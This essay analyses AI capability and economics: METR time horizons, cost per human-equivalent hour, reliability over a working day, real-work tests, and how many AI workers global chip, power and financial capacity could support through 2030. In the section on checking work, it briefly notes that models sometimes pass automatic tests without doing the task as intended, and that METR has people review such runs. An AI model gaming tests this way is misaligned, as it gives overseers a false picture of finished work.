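METR measures how long its test tasks take people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of them. It averages the times of those who succeed and uses estimates where it has no reliable times. An AI model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use a computer. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several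 times faster than people.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes later that year, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

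Horizons at 80 percent success are much shorter. Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes, about the same as those of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The technology writer Ramez Naam reads a horizon of about 4 hours for Mythos Preview from METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

METR warns that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that are hard enough. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so estimating it requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. Once a model solves many of those, the data put almost no upper limit on its horizon. Even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence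 interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

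### How far to trust the horizons

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if METR's human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

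The gain in ability needed to multiply a time horizon tenfold also depends on where the horizon starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were almost as easy for AI as those that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are also imprecise, because a small gain in ability can move a model most of the way across that range. Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes at 80 percent success is near the top of it.

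### Does longer work cost more per hour?

A longer horizon may partly reflect greater spending. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord noted in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over seven years models had grown about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. If costs grew faster than horizons, each new record would be harder for an employer to afford.

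Ord calculated a price per human-equivalent hour by dividing the cost of running a model on a task by the time a person would need for it. The costs came from a METR chart that shows the horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. Ord did not use METR's total spending, because METR keeps running a model until its performance stops improving and often spends far more than necessary. On the chart, doubling the spending at first more than doubles the horizon, so the hourly cost falls. It reaches a minimum, which Ord calls the sweet spot, and then rises as the model approaches the limit of its ability.

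| Worker | Length of task | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | At its cheapest | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Where its performance levels off | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | At its cheapest | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours, its limit | $350 |
| Human software engineer | Any | About $120 |

On these figures, GPT-5 needs about $10 of computing for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. The second task is less than three times as long but costs about 25 times as much. A model working at its 50 percent horizon also fails half the time, and the employer has to pay for the failed attempts too.

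Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their cheapest. He concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that practical use of AI would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Redwood Research disputed this in a 2026 reply, which found no rise in the ratio of AI cost to human cost across successive models. Horizons still doubled about every three months when Redwood capped spending on AI at 1/32 of the human cost. At Ord's $120 an hour for an engineer, that cap is $3.75 an hour.

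The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a task near one model's limit can be very expensive for that model but cheap for the next. Suppose one model does one-hour tasks for $4 an hour and two-hour tasks for $120 an hour, and its successor does two-hour tasks for $4 an hour and four-hour tasks for $120 an hour. Each model's hourly cost rises 30-fold when task length doubles, which is the pattern Ord found. But the task length available at $4 an hour doubles from one model to the next, which is what Redwood Research measured.

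Redwood Research and Ord disagree about whether newer models cost more per hour. Redwood Research's evidence is better suited to that question because it compares successive models at a fixed ratio to the human cost. Ord had only a handful of models and did not plot their costs against their release dates. He also suspected that METR's price estimates for OpenAI's models, which were based on the prices of an older model, were several times too high, and those models have the highest costs in his data. His finding about the cost of working near a model's limit is more secure, and it means that the first AI system to do a given kind of work may be too expensive to use for it.

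These prices also give a rough value for *F*, the computing speed an AI worker needs. At $2 per chip-hour and 30 percent utilisation, $3.75 an hour buys about 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is slightly below Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate is hundreds of thousands of times higher. At o3's $350 an hour, *F* would be about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. An AI system therefore needs far less than 10^20 FLOP/s for programming tasks of this kind, though other work may need more.

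### How quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper

Employers who don't need the newest model benefit from rapidly falling prices. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson estimated in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Meanwhile, running the leading models through such tests has become more expensive, because they are larger and generate more text.

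Chips account for a minor part of the fall in prices. At Epoch AI's rate, chip price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49 a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, that is a quarter of a fivefold fall and about a sixth of a tenfold one. Gundlach and his co-authors looked only at open models, whose sellers compete on price, and divided out the effect of cheaper hardware. They credited the remaining factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. Multiplying 3 by 1.49 gives about 4.5, close to the low end of their range. Competition between sellers could explain much of the rest, but it can't keep prices below cost for long.

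If o3 really cost $350 an hour at its limit, an employer would have to wait six to eight months for the price of the same ability to fall to the engineer's $120 an hour, at the rates Gundlach and his co-authors found. With better chips alone, the wait would be 2.7 years.

Total spending can rise even as the price of each ability falls, because people give AI more work and switch to better models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. That $2,400 would pay for 20 hours of work by Ord's software engineer. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

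*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from half a day previously. Dividing the median spending by that time gives about $53 per hour of agent running time. The price per human-equivalent hour could be lower or higher, because an agent may do several hours of human work in one hour or produce nothing useful.

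### Tests on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually score the result. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, is closer to paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer about 29 hours and paid about $630, or roughly $22 an hour. Each AI agent received the client's original brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

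The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In the same year, GPT-5 was completing half of METR's two-hour programming tasks. The projects were much longer than METR's tasks, and many required drawings, models or video that the agents were bad at producing or checking. Those agents are now about a year old, so 2.5 percent is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on ordinary work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that the organisation sets for its employees. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Epoch AI's work is mostly research and writing, which is difficult to score automatically.

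The largest body of evidence comes from inside OpenAI, whose researchers give agents real tasks every day.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 72 percent at answering technical questions, but 35 percent at launching training runs and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved. If they moved on to harder work, the figures understate the progress.

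A rough calculation suggests that the length of task the agents could complete half the time grew much faster than the length they could complete 80 percent of the time. Fitting a curve of METR's type through the midpoints of the two ranges gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The estimated 80 percent horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, but these values are extrapolated from two points, well outside the range of the data, and could easily be wrong.

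Naam reached a similar result with more of the data. He calculated that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for impossible or unclear tasks and faulty tools. Forecasts that extend METR's trend using general capability scores give horizons 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. He also found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than such forecasts predict.

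Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. Its testers are skilled but know nothing about the project beforehand, and Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes METR's tester nearly nine hours might therefore take an OpenAI researcher under an hour. Allowing for the full factor of ten reduces the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. The rest probably reflects how messy real work is. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

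### Can agents do research?

A trial with academic researchers tested AI agents' judgement as well as their engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, an employer would usually rely on the same kind of expert to decide whether the work was good enough.

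OpenAI's researchers described a similar division of labour. They credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas together with agents. They also thought people were better at choosing which ideas to pursue, but one doubted that this advantage would last long.

Agents can be very valuable without being drop-in workers. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, and the researchers didn't have to give anything up. But their answers suggest that the agents do the work of many people, as long as other people direct them.

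People also work faster with newer models. In METR's small trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The trial compared two AI models, so it did not measure the speed-up over working without AI, and it tested only a task whose result a computer could time.

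It is less clear how much this help speeds up AI development as a whole. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's index of model ability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. It judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. According to Naam, however, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, some of the apparent effect of AI labour comes from more chips.

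### Reliability over a working day

An employee who did half of all tasks wrong would not keep the job, so a 50 percent horizon overstates how much work an employer could hand over. Ord proposed a simple way to convert it to other success rates in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

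**Chance of success = 2^(−*t* / *h*)**

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50 percent horizon. Solving for *t* gives the longest task the agent can do at a required success rate. This is 0.32 times *h* for 80 percent success and 0.0145 times *h* for 99 percent. With a 16-hour horizon, that is about 5 hours at 80 percent and about 14 minutes at 99 percent.

The same formula gives a 71 percent chance of getting through an eight-hour day without a fatal mistake, and an 18 percent chance for a 40-hour week. People notice and correct many of their mistakes. An agent that did the same would make fatal mistakes less often and therefore have a longer horizon.

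Mythos Preview's measured horizon at 80 percent success is about 4 hours, somewhat below the predicted 5. The next table compares Ord's formula with a METR-style curve that passes through 16 hours at 50 percent and 4 hours at 80 percent.

| Required success rate | Ord's formula | METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
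| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |

The formula did much worse for Opus 4.5. Ord's formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes from the model's 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, over three times the 27 minutes that METR measured. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its mistakes had come at random and at the same rate in every task, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. A model fails more short tasks than a constant failure rate implies because there are some it cannot do at all.

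Nobody has measured a 99 percent horizon properly. METR explains that doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 10 to 14 minutes in the table therefore only roughly indicate how far a model with a 16-hour horizon might be from the reliability many employers would want.

Running a model again after it fails helps only with tasks on which it sometimes succeeds.

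### Checking and learning on the job

Once AI is cheap to run, checking its work and redoing the failures can cost much more than the computing. Suppose an employer lets an agent try each task first, has a person check the result, and has a person do the task from scratch if the agent failed:

**Cost per finished task = *a* + *c* + (1 − *s*) × *w***

In this formula, *a* is the cost of the agent's attempt, *c* the cost of checking it, *s* the agent's success rate and *w* the cost of having a person do the task. For example, if the task would take two hours for an engineer who costs $120 an hour, *w* is $240. If checking takes half an hour at the same rate, *c* is $60.

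| Cost of the agent's attempt | Total at 50% success | Total at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| $240 (GPT-5 at two hours, in Ord's estimate) | $420 | $348 |
| $7.50 (1/32 of the human cost) | $187.50 | $115.50 |
| Nothing | $180 | $108 |

At the highest price, the employer would save money by not using AI. At $7.50, using AI saves about a fifth of the $240 even if it succeeds only half the time. Making the computing free would then save another $7.50 per task, while raising the success rate from 50 to 80 percent would save $72. Better chips can indirectly help raise the success rate by letting developers train larger models or run them for longer on each task.

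Automatic tests can check much of a program, but models sometimes pass a test without doing the task as intended, so METR has people review suspicious runs. In other kinds of work, as Lee observes, people may disagree about whether a finished task was done well, and the goal may change during the work.

People also get better at a job as they learn about the employer, its customers and its past decisions. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, so an AI model that matches those times is comparable to someone in their first days at work. If an experienced employee is ten times as fast, a task that METR counts as an hour costs the employer $12 instead of $120. GPT-5's $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks would then be slightly too expensive, but $3.75 an hour would still be cheap.

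Developers normally leave a model's parameters fixed while it works for a customer, so the model must rely on notes, files and instructions for what an employee would remember. This works better where knowledge is written down, as it tends to be in programming, than where much of it comes from conversations.

METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them at once. A model with a short time horizon could therefore take over a lot of routine work if the employer redesigned the job by dividing it into independent pieces. A drop-in worker would make that redesign unnecessary.

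## How many AI workers the world's chips could run

The number of AI workers that the world's chips could run is as uncertain as *F*, the computing speed each worker needs. For work that AI already does, an analyst can estimate the number without using *F*, by dividing the tokens a set of chips produces in a day by the tokens a model uses to do a person's daily work.

### OpenAI's seven million workers

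In October 2025 Epoch AI made this calculation for OpenAI. It estimated that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used 44 percent of it to run models. Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30 percent utilisation, at which the chips running models perform about 10^25 useful operations a day. A language model does about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, its main model at the time, but Epoch AI guessed that it uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. The chips could then generate between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

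Epoch AI also estimated output from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. If these averaged 4,000 tokens, and other software that calls OpenAI's models added another 25%, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 19 trillion.

Converting tokens to workers is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. METR's tests allow a more direct comparison, because they show that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens.

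| Basis of the conversion | Needed per worker | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
| METR's tasks, low token use | 800,000 tokens a day | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, high token use | 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 million |
| Carlsmith's central brain estimate | 10^15 FLOP/s | About 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the token-based conversions into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The METR conversion deserves more weight than the one based on thinking speed because it is based on completed work. But METR's tasks are mostly programming, and the ratio varies widely between kinds of work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would take.

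Seven million is over three times the staff of the world's largest employer. The count covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could have replaced seven million employees. OpenAI was also using the chips to serve ChatGPT's users, and would have had to turn those users away to run all seven million AI workers.

### Why the brain estimate gives fewer workers

Dividing 10^25 operations a day by a brain's 10^15 a second gives about 116,000 workers, roughly 60 times fewer than the token method. (Epoch AI's essay calls the gap 500-fold, which its own figures do not support.)

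Working hours explain a factor of three in the difference between the two estimates. The brain calculation counts workers that run day and night, while the token calculation counts eight-hour workdays. The 116,000 AI workers in the brain calculation would therefore do about as much as 350,000 people working eight hours a day.

The remaining factor of 20 comes from *F*. If 10^25 operations do the daily work of 7 million people, one person's workday takes 1.4 × 10^18 operations. Spread over eight hours, that is about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a twentieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. A low figure is plausible for office work, which uses only some of a brain's abilities. But this figure is based on tasks that GPT-5 can do, and the tasks it cannot do may need far more computing. If a drop-in worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the same chips would do the work of 350,000 people.

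### Reading and writing use chips differently

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) models how many tokens could be produced if all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open model from Moonshot AI. There were about 3.4 million of these chips, and they made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

A model first reads the input, processing all the tokens at once. This takes a lot of arithmetic, but the chips fetch each parameter from memory only once. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to fetch the parameters again, along with the intermediate results stored during reading. The chips' arithmetic speed therefore limits how fast a model can read, while their memory speed limits how fast it can write.

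The parameters of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200s can fetch 576,000 gigabytes a second from memory, so one pass through the parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds. Each token a user receives needs a pass, so writing 1,000 tokens takes at least 0.87 seconds, but many users can share each pass. Suppose 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. Fetching data for all of them takes about 0.92 seconds and the arithmetic only 0.15, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. With about 870 users, fetching and arithmetic each take 1.3 seconds. Beyond that, adding users makes everyone wait longer without increasing the number of tokens the rack writes per second.

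This calculation assumes that the chips can work on one group's input while they write another group's answers. Providers can also use a small model to guess the next few tokens and let the large one check them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2 when memory is the bottleneck.

Real chips fall short of these ideals. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs from SemiAnalysis and found that chips achieved about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their peak memory speed. At those speeds, a GB200 rack would generate about 400,000 tokens a second.

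Longer inputs reduce output. All the racks together would produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. Output falls 40-fold when the input is 16 times as long because a model relates each token to all the earlier ones, and the arithmetic for this grows with the square of the length. The stored results that the chips fetch for every new token also grow. Epoch AI is inconsistent about whether arithmetic or memory limits output more at this length. Its formulas imply that arithmetic does, but it also describes long coding requests as especially dependent on memory.

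### From tokens to workers

The next table converts these outputs to workers, using the 0.8 to 8 million tokens a workday from METR's tasks.

| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output, tokens a second | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 200 million to 2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5 to 54 million |

The middle row is closest to the average request from a coding agent, although a long coding session can reach several hundred thousand tokens. The bottom row may be too pessimistic for such sessions because Epoch AI treated every request as new, while a real agent can reuse much of what it stored in earlier steps.

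Both the choice of model and the token rates are assumptions. The rates come from GPT-5, and nobody has shown that Kimi K2.6 would need the same number of tokens for a day's work. Kimi K2.6 scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index, but OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 scores higher and costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of that price as profit and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 would cost nearly four times as much to run, which would reduce the middle row to between 17 million and 170 million workers.

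The model also leaves out the other 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, but developers would not use all their chips to run workers. If they all used 44 percent, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, these two corrections would almost cancel out.

Current use suggests that the modelled capacity of 20 billion output tokens a second is too high. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers process about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output. At eight input tokens for each output token, that is under 600 million output tokens a second, about a thirty-fifth of the modelled capacity. H100 rents rose in 2026, which should not have happened if the rest were spare. Much of the hardware is presumably training models, running larger ones than Kimi K2.6 or held in reserve for the busiest hours of the day.

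### Comparison with the human workforce

The world has about 30 million software engineers, though estimates range from 20 to 50 million. In the middle row, the chips could do at least twice as much work as all of them on tasks that AI can do, while in the bottom row they might replace fewer than a fifth of them.

The comparison is less favourable for office work in general. About a third of the tasks in US jobs can be done remotely. If the same share applied to the working time of the world's 3.5 billion workers, remote tasks would take up the time of about 1.2 billion people, though the real number is probably lower because manual work is more common in poorer countries. Only the most optimistic figures in the table reach that level.

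The largest economic effects would require even more AI workers. In an essay, Epoch AI calculated that automating remote work would double US GDP if other work were a severe bottleneck, and increase GDP more than tenfold if AI could easily make up for a shortage of other work. Both results assume tens of billions of AI workers.

### Demand is growing faster than supply

Epoch AI expects the capacity to run a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year. Total memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1-fold, so arithmetic would limit growth in the long run. At 3.4-fold a year, the 65 to 650 million workers in the middle row at the end of 2025 would grow to 10 billion between 2028 and 2030.

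If the computing power of the chips sold each year keeps growing only 2.5-fold annually, growth in the computing power of the total stock will eventually slow to that rate. In that case, the estimate in the middle row would reach 10 billion workers between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2031.

Demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, judging by Google's traffic and an estimate for all providers. If supply grows 3.4-fold a year, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold a year, which would eliminate even a 35-fold surplus of capacity in a little over three years.

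Heavy users show how much demand could still grow. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers reportedly have an allowance of $300 a day, which Epoch AI calculates would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily matched the Meta figure, they would together need 200 million output tokens a second, rising to 4 billion at the Apple figure. At the longest inputs, the modelled chips could supply only 500 million a second.

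These growth rates don't measure demand for AI labour directly. Google's traffic includes automatic summaries of search results, and some of the growth comes from small, cheap models. Prices also changed over the period. If demand for large models exceeds supply, Epoch AI expects their prices to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models, which improve quickly enough that users might lose little.

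### Factories, packaging and memory

TSMC makes most of the advanced chips used for AI. In June its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Capacity for its two newest manufacturing processes was still short in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

Packaging is also in short supply. TSMC's CoWoS process connects a processor to its high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all leading AI chips need this kind of connection. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives over 130,000, rising to 200,000. Packaging capacity would therefore grow by a factor of 1.5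 to 2.1 in a year.

The speed of Nvidia's fastest chip has grown by 62 percent a year. If each wafer yielded as many chips as before, this growth in packaging would allow computing supply to grow 2.5- to 3.5-fold, about the range of the two trends above. But newer chips take up more of each wafer because Nvidia now joins two large dies in each package. So even if TSMC meets its target, packaging leaves little room for supply to grow faster than it already does.

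TSMC has trouble expanding more quickly because its own suppliers are stretched. By July it expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had planned. Tom's Hardware reports that equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, compared with three to six months before. A Blackwell chip also reportedly spends three to four times as long on the test machines as its predecessor, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, could need seven times as long.

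Even so, TSMC is investing heavily. In October it kept its 2026 capital budget at $60 to $64 billion and said it would spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

Only three suppliers of DRAM, a type of computer memory, remain. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies believes shortages have given them unprecedented power over prices. Since AI chips need a lot of memory to generate tokens quickly, a shortage could limit the number of AI workers even if TSMC made enough processors.

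### Power and buildings

The world's AI chips draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024.

Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster than its power capacity, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI. The difference implies that these sites get about 43 percent more computing from each watt every year. The largest site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 760,000 by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. That would match Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total computing capacity the previous autumn.

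The electricity needed for AI labour depends heavily on how much computing each worker requires. OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 340 megawatts at the H100's rated power, or 48 watts for each of the estimated 7 million workers. A billion workers would then draw 48 gigawatts before cooling, which is manageable. But if the same chips can run only 400,000 workers, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, each worker draws 840 watts, and a billion would need 840 gigawatts, almost a quarter of the electricity the world generates.

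Electricity can be a constraint even when the world has enough of it, because a data centre needs a large supply in one place by a particular date. UA.News' *Alphabet reports negative free cash flow of $9.07 billion*, which summarises a Channel NewsAsia report from October, lists electrical capacity and advanced chips as continuing constraints on the industry.

### Paying for the chips

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

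However, this spending has outgrown the cash that the companies' businesses generate. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was growing 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23 percent. It projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reported that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion. It was the first such deficit in data going back to 2011.

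The companies still report profits because they spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life in their accounts. They can also borrow and sell shares. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $29 billion from debt and about $12.4 billion by selling shares. In an August article, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. But lenders and shareholders now have more influence over how fast the supply of chips grows, and they may want evidence that AI workers earn enough to pay for the chips.

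Financial analysts expect spending to level off after 2027. The consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year from then until 2030. If spending levels off, the computing power of the chips sold each year would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. These forecasts could easily be too low, since the four largest companies' own spending plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to over $720 billion by July.

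### A forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied how large training runs could get by 2030, given limits on electricity, chips, training data and the speed of communication between chips. It found that electricity was the tightest limit and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible. That is 400 times its estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

A 100-day run of that size would take about 77 million H100-equivalents at 30 percent utilisation, 70 times the 1.1 million expected at Colossus 2 in July 2026. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach that level in early 2030, so the forecast is on track by this measure. Known plans fall short of that trend. The largest site that Epoch AI lists for January 2028 would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 6.5 million on the trend. Companies may announce larger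 sites, and developers can divide a training run among several sites, but the study's conclusion depends on four more years of rapid construction.

If developers build that much capacity, they could use it to run AI workers once training ends. At the ratio Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, 77 million H100-equivalents would do the work of about 1.1 billion people on tasks that GPT-5 can do.

### Would the first capable workers be scarce?

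Some forecasters expect large numbers of AI workers as soon as a capable system exists, because its developer will already own the chips that trained it. Tom Davidson estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, the same chips could write 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies writing ten tokens a second each. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much data, takes 100 times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run. If training takes equally long, each such increase lets the training chips run ten times as many copies. Aschenbrenner suggested that developers might be able to run 100 million human-equivalents soon after creating AGI.

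But a copy that writes as fast as a person may get less work done. At the token rates from METR's tasks, Davidson's 3 million tokens a second would do the work of only 32,000 to 320,000 people. The first system able to do a whole job may be even less efficient, since developers will probably build it by letting a very large model think at length. If it needed 100 times as much computing per workday as GPT-5, Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers for OpenAI would fall to 70,000. It might also need long inputs to keep track of the job, and these reduce output in Epoch AI's model.

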